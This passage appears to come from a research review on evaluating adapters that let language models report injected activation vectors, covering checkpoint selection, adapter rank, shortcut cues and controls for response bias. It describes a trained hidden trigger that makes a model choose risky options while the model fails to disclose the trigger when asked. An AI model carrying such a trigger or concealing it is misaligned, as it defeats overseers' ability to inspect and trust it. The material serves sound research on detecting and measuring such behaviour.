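An obvious remedy is to choose the checkpoint using prompts that did not occur in training. The closest parallel comes from domain generalisation, where researchers train image classifiers on several kinds of picture, called domains, and test them on another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare methods and ways of choosing among the resulting models. They could choose a model by its accuracy on:

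- new images from the training domains, which corresponds to a shared-prompt split;
- each training domain in turn, after training on the others;
- images from the test domain itself.

The table shows test accuracy in per cent for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method meant to find features that predict the label in the same way in every domain. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits whose colour relates to the label differently in each domain.

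| Images used to choose the model | Ordinary training, average of seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain in turn | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Choosing a model on familiar domains worked fairly well on average. With ordinary training, it scored about two points lower than choosing on the test domain, or about one point lower without Colored MNIST. Choosing on a held-out domain did even worse, so a shifted validation set does not help if it differs from the test data in other ways. Colored MNIST is an exception because a cue that helps in one domain can mislead in another. It differs from the other datasets much as renaming the commands in Sokoban differs from rephrasing a prompt. Validation on familiar prompts may be an adequate guide to small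 changes in wording, but a poor one to prompts that change the correct answer.

The Colored MNIST results also show how choosing a model on the test domain can mislead researchers. IRM appears to be almost 12 points better than ordinary training when they choose on the test domain, but it has no advantage when they choose on the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider choosing on the test domain a valid way to compare methods and report it only for reference. Even then, they trained every model for a fixed number of steps and evaluated only the final checkpoint, at most 20 times per method. Early stopping on the test domain would have used that domain again at every evaluation during training.

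The more checkpoints a researcher compares, the more the best score tends to be inflated by chance. If ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80% on new prompts and each is tested on 100 examples, the standard error of each score is 4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average. In practice the inflation is smaller because checkpoints tested on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, but the best score is still biased upward.

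Worse, the researcher may select a rule that works only because of how the test set differs from the training set. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found this in VQA-CP, a visual question answering benchmark. Its creators split the data so that the most common training answers to each type of question were rare in the test set, so a model that guessed from the question alone should have done badly. But VQA-CP had no validation set with the same shift, and most researchers therefore chose their models on the test set.

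To show how easily this could go wrong, Teney and colleagues built a program that chose answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training. Without using the images, it answered 83% of the yes/no test questions correctly, while the best earlier method in their comparison got 73%. Its score dropped to 55% on questions held out from the training distribution.

They also trained a model with an adjustable penalty for relying on the question alone. The penalty that gave the best test score raised overall test accuracy from 39% to 55% but lowered accuracy on the training distribution from 65% to 54%. Test accuracy nearly doubled on yes/no questions but barely changed on questions that needed neither yes, no nor a number, which are much harder to guess. The researchers who chose models by test score had therefore mostly selected for better guesses about how the test was built.

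The same thing could happen with an injection adapter. Suppose all the new prompts ask whether the model's processing is unaltered, so that "no" now counts as a detection. A researcher who chose the highest-scoring checkpoint might pick one that answers "no" to every question during an injection. Mixing ordinary and reversed questions would make that mistake less likely.

The safest arrangement is to choose the checkpoint on one group of new prompts and run the final test on another. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) did this with medical data, reserving one environment solely for choosing models. In some experiments, a misleading cue was deliberately made less reliable in that environment than in training, but more reliable than in the test. A researcher could likewise choose a checkpoint on wording that differs moderately from the training prompts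 and test it on wording that differs more.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends several test domains, because it is harder to overfit model selection to all of them at once. It also measures possible leakage from test data by comparing the test accuracy of the model chosen on that data with that of the model chosen on familiar data. For an adapter, a large difference would mean that the choice of checkpoint strongly affects the score on new prompts, either because the adapter's ability to handle new wording changed during training or because the test was small enough for luck to matter.

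## Are smaller adapters more prone to shortcuts?

Thompson and colleagues suspected that a very small adapter would learn a response bias more easily than a specific ability, and their lower-rank adapters did tend to give more wrong "yes" answers during injections. A plausible counterargument is that small adapters are safer, and experiments that vary adapter size give some support to both views.

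### Two arguments about capacity

A rank-1 update to a matrix is enough for the rule "if disturbed, say yes". The one number it computes measures how disturbed the activations are, and the one vector it adds favours "yes". The intended rule also has to take the question into account. Suppose the activations record two facts separately: d is 1 if there was an injection, and q is 1 if the prompt asks about injections. The update's push towards "yes" then has the form

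αd + βq + γ

On unrelated questions, where q = 0, the push should be zero with or without an injection, which requires γ = 0 and α = 0. But then the push on a detection question is β in both cases, so the adapter can't detect the injection, whereas the shortcut needs only a positive α.

A higher rank does not remove this obstacle by itself, because BAx is linear in x at every rank. Either the activations must already combine the two facts, or a later nonlinear step in the model must combine them. Extra directions can help by passing more information to such steps. But even a rank-1 adapter usually has many directions in total, because researchers often update seven matrices in each layer, which makes 434 directions in a 62-layer model like the Gemma model in the injection study. The argument is therefore strong for a rank-1 update to a single matrix and much weaker for a rank-4 adapter spread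 over the whole model.

The opposing argument is that an adapter with little capacity has less room to memorise individual wordings, so it may have to rely on something the prompts have in common. If it is too small to contain the ability itself, it can succeed only by drawing on what the frozen model can already do, which means training has elicited the ability rather than taught it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much an adapter has absorbed from its training data. They add up the loss on each of the n training examples at the moment the model first meets it, before it has learned from that example, and subtract the loss that the finished model would have on n new examples:

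EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here θ_{i−1} are the weights just before example i, and θ* are the final weights. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. In an invented detection run with 12,000 examples, the loss is half a bit on each of the first 1,000 answers and close to zero on the rest, so the adapter has absorbed about 500 bits. The rank-4 update to one matrix in the first section's example has more than 65 trainable numbers for each of those bits.

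Storage capacity is thus unlikely to limit adapters of ordinary size on such an easy task. Even a rank-1 adapter would have plenty of room for a response bias, and probably for the habits attached to 40 pieces of text. The measure can't be used to tell which of these the adapter learned, because Donoway and colleagues define the test loss on data from the training distribution.

Rank can still affect which solution training finds. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, there are no spurious local minima when the adapter's rank is sufficiently higher than the target update needs. A spurious local minimum is a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. A low-rank adapter might therefore learn a poor rule even when it could represent a better one.

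### A planted cue

Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *LoRA Users Beware*, planting a shortcut in the training data and varying the adapter rank. They used five models with between 22 million and 8 billion weights, from the Snowflake Arctic, OpenELM and Llama 3 families, and four classification datasets, including IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative. To create the shortcut, they picked one class and inserted a date, a country name or an HTML tag into some or all of its training examples. They then trained adapters at ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64.

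Inserting a single date into a review could determine how an adapter classified it. When every training example of one class contained a date, a rank-64 adapter assigned 24,686 of 25,000 test reviews to that class after dates were added to all of them. An adapter trained with dates in the other class instead assigned 24,488 reviews to that other class. An adapter trained without inserted dates split the same reviews 14,003 to 10,997.

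To compare ranks, Sekhsaria and colleagues tested each adapter on clean text and on text with the cue inserted as in training. They took the difference in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, as their measure of reliance on the cue. In the weak-cue condition, each affected example contained one inserted item. In the strong-cue condition, the insertions amounted to 10% of the example's length. The table gives the difference in percentage points on IMDB, with the cue in half of one class's examples:

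| Model and cue | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic, 335 million weights, weak, country | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| Arctic, 335 million weights, weak, HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Arctic, 335 million weights, weak, date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Arctic, 335 million weights, strong, country | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| Arctic, 335 million weights, strong, HTML tag | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
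| Arctic, 335 million weights, strong, date | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

When the cue was weak, reliance on it increased with rank for countries and HTML tags but decreased slightly for dates. When the cue was strong, reliance decreased as rank increased for all three, mostly between ranks 1 and 16. Sekhsaria and colleagues conclude that a higher rank makes an adapter more vulnerable to a weak cue and less vulnerable to a strong one.

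In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, an undergraduate thesis that extends this work, Mateos Salles (2026) explains the pattern by how many directions each rule needs. The cue shifts the model's representation of a text in roughly one direction, which even a rank-1 adapter can capture, while the real task needs several. When the cue is weak, the shortcut alone is supposed to be enough to minimise the training loss, so extra rank only sharpens the shortcut. When the cue is strong, the shortcut no longer explains all the data, and extra rank goes into learning the task.

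The account of weak cues does not fit these experiments well. In both conditions, half of one class has the cue, so the cue predicts the label equally well and leaves the same examples unexplained. The conditions differ only in the number of inserted items. A simpler explanation is that one country name in a long review is hard to learn, and higher-rank adapters learn it sooner. When a tenth of the text is the cue, every adapter learns it, and higher-rank ones also learn more of the task. Mateos Salles presents the theory as a consistent set of assumptions, not a proof.

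The measure also mixes reliance on the cue with skill at the task. With K classes and the cue in a share s of one class's test examples, the difference in balanced accuracy is

(s / K) × (R_cue − R_clean)

where R_cue and R_clean are the adapter's accuracy on those examples with and without the cue. On IMDB, s / K is ½ ÷ 2, or ¼. Imagine two adapters that always obey the cue. One recognises 60% of that class without it and the other 90%. Their differences are 10 points and 2.5 points, although both are completely under the cue's control.

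On CommonSenseQA, a question-answering dataset with five classes, the largest possible difference is about 10 points. With a strong cue, the difference for the two Arctic models ranges from 8.99 to 10.04 at every rank, which is so close to the maximum that it leaves almost no room for an effect of rank.

Training time is another complication. The thesis reports strong-cue results for the smallest model, with 22 million weights, after different numbers of training steps:

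| Rank | After 500 steps | After 5,000 steps | After 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.14 | 6.95 | 5.27 |
| 16 | 8.26 | 5.07 | 4.46 |
| 32 | 7.71 | 4.72 | 4.50 |
| 64 | 6.97 | 4.26 | 4.34 |

Rank 1 was 13 points worse than rank 64 after 500 steps, but less than one point worse after 30,000 steps, so most of the apparent effect of rank in this model came from how fast the adapters learned. In the largest model, with 8 billion weights, the strong-cue difference on IMDB was below one point at every rank.

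There are exceptions in both directions. As adapter rank increased from 1 to 64 in OpenELM's 3-billion-weight model, reliance on the strong cue fell from 8.64 to 1.19 points on IMDB but rose from 4.6 to 8.76 points on CommonSenseQA. The experiments show convincingly that adapters of any rank can learn a planted shortcut, but they do not establish a general relationship between rank and reliance on the shortcut.

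The planted cue also differs from the suspected shortcut in the injection study. The date predicts the class on its own, whereas Thompson and colleagues balanced their prompts so that no wording predicted an injection. Their low-rank adapters may have learned the right cue, the injected vector, but applied it to the wrong questions.

### Replacing the adapter with one vector

An adapter's rank is an upper limit on the number of directions it can use, and it may use far fewer. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 adapters for Gemma 3 12B on tasks known for surprising generalisation. In one task, the model learned to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in multiple-choice scenarios. The researchers then asked it about its own attitude to risk, which the training data never mentioned. In another,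 it learned the outputs of an unnamed numerical function and then had to describe the function.

For each task, they trained an adapter on a single layer and recorded the vector BAx that it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors, the cosine similarity had an absolute value close to 1. The adapter could have used 64 directions, but it added vectors along almost exactly one. The vectors could still vary in size or sign from token to token, so this result alone does not show that the update was constant.

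A replacement test can check whether the variation matters. The researcher removes the adapter and adds the same vector v at that point for every input:

h′ = h + v

Researchers can extract the vector v from the adapter, for instance by averaging the adapter's additions, or train it directly on the task. Only the extracted vector tests what this particular adapter does. Training v directly can show that some constant addition is enough for the task, but the adapter may have found a different solution.

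Wang and colleagues tested both vectors extracted from adapters and vectors trained directly. For the function 3x + 2, extracted vectors reproduced part of the adapter's success, with more variation and weaker generalisation. Directly trained vectors matched or outperformed the adapters on the risk, function and location tasks. In preliminary experiments on the risk task, a vector trained on one layer also reached a higher validation accuracy than a LoRA on the same layer. However, the vectors are not unique, since repeated training on the function task with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

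If a behaviour survives the replacement, it does not need an update that changes with the input. The behaviour may still depend on the input in complicated ways, because the frozen model continues to process the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options if the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. A constant vector, always added at the last token before the answer, achieved almost perfect validation accuracy on this task.

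Their tentative explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. The vector may change the last token's search vectors so that attention picks up a signal from the trigger when there is one and no signal otherwise. The trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the original model's search vectors at the last token in all layers, which supports this explanation.

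Choosing where to add the vector can also introduce some dependence on the input. For the function and location tasks, the researchers added the vector only at the code name that stood for the function or city. The vector is constant, but the researchers decided which inputs receive it.

In the injection study, this test would replace the detection adapter with its average addition, then repeat both the detection prompts and the unrelated questions. If the model still detected injections, the frozen model would have to be distinguishing injected activations from clean ones. If the model still detected injections but stopped giving wrong "yes" answers to unrelated questions, the bias would depend on the part of the update that varies with the input. If both behaviours survived, the test would not separate them, because a constant vector could make the frozen model report disturbances or just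 make a disturbed model more likely to say "yes". An adapter that covers many layers would need a vector for each updated matrix, and a failed replacement might then mean only that the averages were too crude.

The same work somewhat supports the view that smaller adapters generalise better. On the function and location tasks, adapters on all layers showed almost none of the intended generalisation, while adapters on one well-chosen layer did better. Wang and colleagues think the single-layer adapters probably avoided overfitting to the training set. Both kinds had rank 64, so the improvement came from updating fewer matrices. The comparison somewhat favours the single-layer adapters because the researchers picked the best layer by its test performance.

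Good validation accuracy did not ensure this kind of generalisation. On the trigger task, adapters and vectors were almost perfect on new examples of the trained choice, but both did worse than the original model when asked whether they had a hidden trigger.

### Adapters with a handful of numbers

Much smaller adapters can still change a model's performance considerably. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, fix almost everything in the update and train only a few coefficients:

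W′ = W + UΣ(Σ_i v_i P_i)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix, and the P_i are fixed random matrices. Only the coefficients v_i are trained, and all the updated matrices can share them. Training 13 coefficients with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83% with 13 coefficients and 84% with 120.

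Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes at the precision used, far too little to contain the mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Part of the gain may simply be adaptation to the test's format. The gain is measured from an untrained score of 76%, but another of their comparisons gives the same untrained model 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure taken from earlier work. If the 12-point difference comes from the prompt or the scoring, adaptation to the format could account for much of the gain.

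The result also depends on the model. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested adapters with up to four numbers in *How Low Can You Go* and found gains of at most 1.9 points on Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. On Qwen2.5-7B, training four numbers by reinforcement learning added 6.9 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, while an ordinary rank-32 LoRA added 28.5. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training, which would make its abilities unusually easy to elicit.

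A small adapter can also fail because training missed a good solution. Kulkarni and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimisation, which tries values for the adapter's trainable numbers and uses the scores to choose the next values. With two trainable numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 2.2 points, while Bayesian optimisation raised it by 7.1. Each pair of runs used the same random matrices, so the better solution was available to both methods.

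Low-rank LoRA can recover much of the benefit of full fine-tuning. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct recovered 73–90% of the improvement in reasoning performance from full fine-tuning, with about 0.03% as many trainable parameters.

These results support the idea that a tiny adapter succeeds mainly by using what the frozen model can already do. But those existing abilities can also enable a shortcut. The frozen model can already answer "yes", and an adapter may need very few parameters to make it do so more often when its activations are unusual. If an adapter with 13 parameters detected injections, that would be good evidence against memorised wordings, because it would have little room to store them, but it would not be evidence against a response bias.

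### A rank sweep that could settle the question

Rank on its own is weak evidence about what an adapter learned. Success at low rank makes it less likely that the adapter stores a large amount of new information, but that success could come from either the intended ability or a simple shortcut. A high-rank adapter may use only a few directions. To test whether rank affects reliance on shortcuts in the injection task, researchers would have to train many adapters that differ in rank and as little else as possible.

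An experiment could use ranks 1, 4, 16 and 64, update the same matrices in every run, and train at least ten adapters per rank with different random seeds. The same seeds should set the order of the training examples at every rank, so that adapters can be matched across ranks. Suppose the true rate of wrong "yes" answers is 15% at rank 4 and 5% at rank 64, and adapters of the same rank vary with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With one adapter per rank, the standard error of the difference is 8 × √2, or about 11 points, which is larger than the 10-point difference itself. With ten independent adapters per rank, it falls to 8 × √(2/10), or about 3.6 points.

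The adapters also need to have learned the task equally well. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a single-seed rank sweep in which a BERT model's validation accuracy on a three-way classification task rose from 33.3% (chance) at rank 1 to 55.4% at rank 16. Researchers would learn little from comparing shortcuts in those two adapters, because the rank-1 adapter had learned almost nothing. They should therefore compare checkpoints at the same training loss, for example when the average loss on the answer word first falls to 0.1 and again when it falls to 0.01. They should keep early stopping off until then and report any adapter that never reaches a given loss.

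Each rank needs its own learning rate because the effect of a given rate on the model depends on the size of the update. Morris and colleagues therefore tried seven rates at every size. Choosing the rate by training loss would keep the held-out prompts and control questions out of the decision.

At each matched checkpoint, the researchers would test detection on held-out prompts and ask control questions with and without an injection. The main explanations predict different results:

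| Explanation | Wrong "yes" answers during an injection | Detection on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Small adapters favour the simplest rule | Fall as rank rises | No clear prediction |
| Large adapters memorise wordings | No clear prediction | Falls as rank rises |
| Rank mainly affects learning speed | Similar at every rank | Similar at every rank |

The first two could both be true, in which case a higher rank would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. A researcher who measured only control questions would then choose the highest rank, and one who measured only new wordings would choose the lowest. Running the replacement test on the same checkpoints would show whether the rank-64 adapters use more directions than the rank-4 ones. If they don't, any difference between them probably comes from the course of training, not the extra capacity.

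## Which controls separate the intended ability from a response bias?

The control questions in that experiment don't rule out several rival explanations, but other controls can eliminate some of them. Researchers developed most of these controls on models without adapters, where the dispute over introspection began, and they work the same way on models with adapters.

### Control questions with known answers

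For this control, the researcher keeps the vector, layer, strength and injected tokens the same and replaces the detection question with an unrelated one, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The best measure is a difference in logits, the scores that a model gives to possible tokens before converting them into probabilities. Let s be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The part of the injection's effect that is specific to the detection question is

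S = (s_detection, injected − s_detection, clean) − (s_control, injected − s_control, clean)

If an injection pushes all questions equally towards "yes", S is zero.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that S was nearly zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They injected a concept vector over the tokens of a short sentence and asked whether the model had detected a thought there. The strongest injection at the earliest layer moved the model's answer to the detection question 3.19 logits towards "yes", and moved its answers to factual questions whose correct answer was "no" by 3.22. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by only 0.01 on average. A researcher without the control questions could have reported excellent detection, because the strongest setting scored 97.3% on a measure that corrects for the model's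 usual preference for "no". The model still said "no" most of the time, since the 3.19 rise only brought s from its usual −3.96 to −0.77, or about a one in three chance of "yes".

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, reached a more favourable conclusion about Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected the vector only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed it and asked about it in the second turn. They also gave the model a document explaining how it might have access to its earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. They compared this rise of 39.1 points with the shifts on 34 control questions:

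| Type of control question | Number | Example | Largest shift towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer clearly "no" | 16 | Are you a human? | below 0.2 points |
| Answer clearly "yes" | 8 | Is water made of hydrogen and oxygen? | below 0.2 points |
| No correct answer | 6 | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| Answer "no", but often mistaken | 4 | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |

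The two studies disagree partly because they use different units. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is an increase of about 4.4 logits. If the probability of "yes" on an obvious question starts at 0.001%, the same increase raises it only to 0.08%. The tiny shifts on obvious questions are therefore compatible with an equal logit increase on every question. The pizza questions are better evidence against an equal increase, because it would have raised a probability of 50% to almost 99%.

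Another possibility is that injection makes the model less certain. That would leave the pizza questions near 50%, barely change the probabilities on obvious questions, and greatly change them on questions like the one about snakes. This fits the table fairly well, and in several of their conditions the often-mistaken questions shifted more than the detection question. But uncertainty alone can't raise the probability of "yes" above 50%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got their best result, 84% accuracy, with a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed salient. Because their accuracy is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, the true-positive rate must have been at least 68%, which is harder to explain away than the 39.9%.

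The remaining disagreement may come from differences in the models and prompts. Without the explanatory document, Qwen's probability of answering "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so a researcher who tried only that prompt would have found almost no effect in Qwen either.

An adapter could also be biased towards "yes" only on questions that resemble the detection question. Lederman and Mahowald tested for this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using Qwen3-235B. The model showed little sign of a bias towards "yes" on simple factual questions. They then kept most of the experimental framing but asked about something else, such as whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, the model said "yes" to these questions as often as it did when asked about itself. At one layer it said "yes" more often about itself, so some of the effect remained. But even there,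 it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The simple factual questions had not revealed this considerable bias.

Easy questions give only limited reassurance. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), injections never changed a correct "no" into "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions put to Gemma 3 27B. This puts the true error rate on such questions below about 3%, with 95% confidence, but the bound does not apply to questions about hands or to other models. Thompson and colleagues asked 24 questions, only four of them about introspection. A better set would consist mostly of questions worded like the detection prompt, with a similar initial probability of "yes".

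### Sham interventions and misleading text

One control is a sham intervention, in which the researcher adds a random vector of the same length as the concept vectors and checks whether the model responds to it as it does to a concept vector. If it does, the model may be detecting any disturbance of its activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that such noise hardly changed the probability that the model would answer "yes".

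Fonseca Rivera and Africa ran this control on their adapter for Gemma 2 9B, which correctly rejected random vectors in 94% of trials. When the prompt named a concept other than the injected one, the adapter still named the right concept in 89% of trials. Both figures need some qualification because the adapter was trained on these situations. Random vectors made up 12.5% of its training examples, and another 25% combined an injection with a prompt that suggested a different concept. In a third control, which does not appear among the training conditions, earlier text primed the model with a different concept, and the adapter was right in only 70% of trials.

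A detector can also reject noise because it is narrow. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors by ten methods and rescaled them to the same length. The adapter detected at least 64% of the vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those used in training (a cosine of about 0.7 or more), and at most 9% of those with a cosine below 0.3. They conclude that the adapter had learned to recognise a family of directions rather than anomalies in general. A sham vector lies outside that family, so the adapter would reject it even if it could not detect concepts in general.

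The right answer to a sham vector depends on the question. If the model is asked whether someone has injected a concept, it should answer "no", but if it is asked whether its processing has been altered, it should answer "yes", since random noise is an alteration. Some explanations in the injection study refer to altered processing, so the researcher would have to settle on one question before scoring the answers.

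Clean trials are still needed alongside the sham ones. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained and tested Gemma 2 9B with injections at a quarter of the model's depth, it reported an injection in every clean trial. They list a detection rate of only 44% for the same setting, which is hard to reconcile with a model that always reports an injection. But with a false-alarm rate of 100%, no detection rate would show that the model can detect injections.

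Misleading text tests a different alternative explanation, that the model notices something odd in its input. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. When the models could report only an injection or no injection, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 3 27B often reported an injection in these trials. With text manipulation as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and overused "injection", while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.

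Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the usual test may reflect a general sense that something is irregular. The two-answer version is weak evidence for this, since it offered no correct description of what had happened. The three-answer version is fairer but harder, and a model could fail it because it does not understand the options. A result from Lederman and Mahowald is evidence against that explanation. They made the model appear to reply to the instructions with a random word such as "Bread", and without an injection it never claimed to detect one. However, a single stray word may be less odd than an instruction to be obsessed. Singh and colleagues expect that training could teach a model to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation, so their result does not predict how an adapter would perform, but it does suggest including text manipulations in the test.

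### Detecting an injection and naming it

A bias towards "yes" cannot produce the name of the right concept, so researchers often count a trial as a success only if the model also names the concept. But the vector may itself make that name more likely, so the model could produce it without any knowledge of its own state. Scoring detection and naming separately shows how far they depend on each other.

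Lederman and Mahowald did this with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, not counting garbled answers, and named between 1.3% and 13.9% of the concepts. Its wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8% of the time, and it also answers "apple" with 97% probability when asked to name a word. The wrong guesses were not related in meaning to the injected concept, whereas a vague impression of the concept should have produced related guesses. Correct names also came later in the answer. When the concept was injected at one of the deeper layers tested, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after about 43.

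They then stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the vector was injected at the middle and later layers. Much of the apparent naming had therefore come from the vector still pushing the model towards the word as it wrote. Thompson and colleagues had already ruled out this effect by injecting only over the prompt, which makes their adapter's 84.6% more convincing.

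Experiments on the model's internal features also separate detection from naming. Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, identified a set of features in Gemma 3 27B, which they call gates, that promote the answer "no" by default and are suppressed by an injection. Resetting the gates to their values without an injection reduced detection by about three-quarters, from 39.5% to 10.1%. In a separate test, the researchers began the answer for the model so that it only had to supply the concept. The same change then reduced correct naming by about a fifth, from 57.7% to 46.2%.

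The separation may not hold in every model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that prompts which improved detection in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also tended to improve identification (r = 0.68 over 24 prompts), though they found no significant relation in two larger models. They measured identification with a numbered list of nine concepts, reshuffled so that no concept kept the same number, so a vector for death can't directly make the number 5 more likely. With the best prompt, the model identified programming with a probability of 99.9% and death with 89%, but never identified cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that the model may still be picking whichever word on the list the injection has made most prominent, and the numbered list doesn't rule this out.

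Failure to name a concept doesn't show that a detection was false, because a model might detect a disturbance without identifying its content. Lederman and Mahowald interpret their results this way. The detection adapter of Thompson and colleagues, which named almost nothing, could have had either this ability or a response bias.

### Reversed questions and arbitrary answers

To separate a bias from detection directly, the researcher can reverse the question and ask whether the model's processing is unaltered. Suppose an injection adds a bias b towards "yes" and a detection signal d towards whichever answer reports the injection. The shifts towards "yes" are then

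ordinary question: b + d
reversed question: b − d

The detection signal d is half the difference between the logit shifts on the ordinary and reversed questions, and the response bias b is half their sum. If injection shifts the ordinary question by 3.0 logits and the reversed one by 2.8, then d is only 0.1 and b is 2.9, so nearly all of the shift is bias. If the shifts are 3.0 and −2.0, d is 2.5 and b is 0.5.

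The calculation fails if injection makes the model less certain. Suppose s starts at −4 on the ordinary question, where the model answers "no", and at +4 on the reversed one, where it answers "yes". An injection that weakens both preferences might move them to −1 and +1. The shifts are then 3 and −3, and the formula gives a strong detection signal with no bias. Factual questions with the answer "yes" would reveal the mistake, because s would fall on those too. The model's answers would also reveal it, because both still mean that there was no injection.

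An arbitrary answer code, like the east/west prompts in the injection study, avoids the words "yes" and "no". The code has to be new to the adapter, because an adapter can memorise a code it was trained on. It helps to score each answer by the old code as well, as the fake environment did in Sokoban, because an adapter may detect the injection but report it in the wrong words.

Asking where the injection took place is a stronger control. Hahami and colleagues showed the same Llama model ten numbered sentences, injected a vector over one of them, and asked for its number. They placed the injection on each sentence in turn, so a model that always gave the same number would score exactly 10%. At the best layer and strength, the model scored 88%. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy against a chance level of 50%. Both abilities disappeared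 when the injection came at later layers. The model's yes/no answers had shown no sign of detection beyond the general push, so it evidently had information about the injection that the yes/no question did not bring out.

*Introspection via localization*, an online post, reports that Gemma 3 27B reached 98% accuracy on a similar task without any training, and argues that such a score cannot be faked. The score comes from 50 predictions at the best of many layers, but it is far too high to be luck. The argument still goes too far, because an injected sentence may attract the model's attention simply by having unusual activations, and the model may then give the number next to it. The model would then be responding to the location of the disturbance, which is more than a response bias, but it need not recognise the disturbance as a change in its own state.

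*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes rank-16 adapters trained on this task. They learn to give the number of the injected sentence, whose position is drawn at random from ten. Each answer is equally likely to be correct, so an adapter that generally prefers one gains nothing from that preference.

Related tasks can test whether the trained ability extends beyond injections. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) tests adapters that report internal signals, such as a neuron's activity, both on ordinary text and under intervention. An adapter that does well only under intervention is detecting anomalies and can't read the signal in its normal state. The detection adapters in the injection study have no such comparison, because their task has no equivalent of a concept the model is thinking about without an injection.

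A bad result on a related task is harder to interpret, as with the transfer tests of Thompson and colleagues. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether models trained to detect injections could resist them. They injected vectors that pushed five models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often after detection training than before, and for Gemma 2 9B the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong injections often made the original models too incoherent to give a usable answer. The result doesn't show that the models failed to detect the vectors, since a model may be able to report a disturbance without being able to correct for it.

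### What the untrained model can already do

Every control on an adapter needs a comparison with the model before training. Several studies found that untrained models detect injections under some prompts, with very few false alarms:

| Model | Study | Detects an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 39.9% | 0.8% |
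| Qwen3-235B, best layer | *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* | 53.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* | 31.7% | 0 of 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 39.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, must also name the concept | *Did I See It or Think It?* | 34.7% | 3 of 972 trials |

"Untrained" here means not trained on this task. All four models had learned to follow instructions, and that seems to matter. Macar and colleagues also tested the version of Gemma 3 27B that had only learned to predict text, and it reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one.

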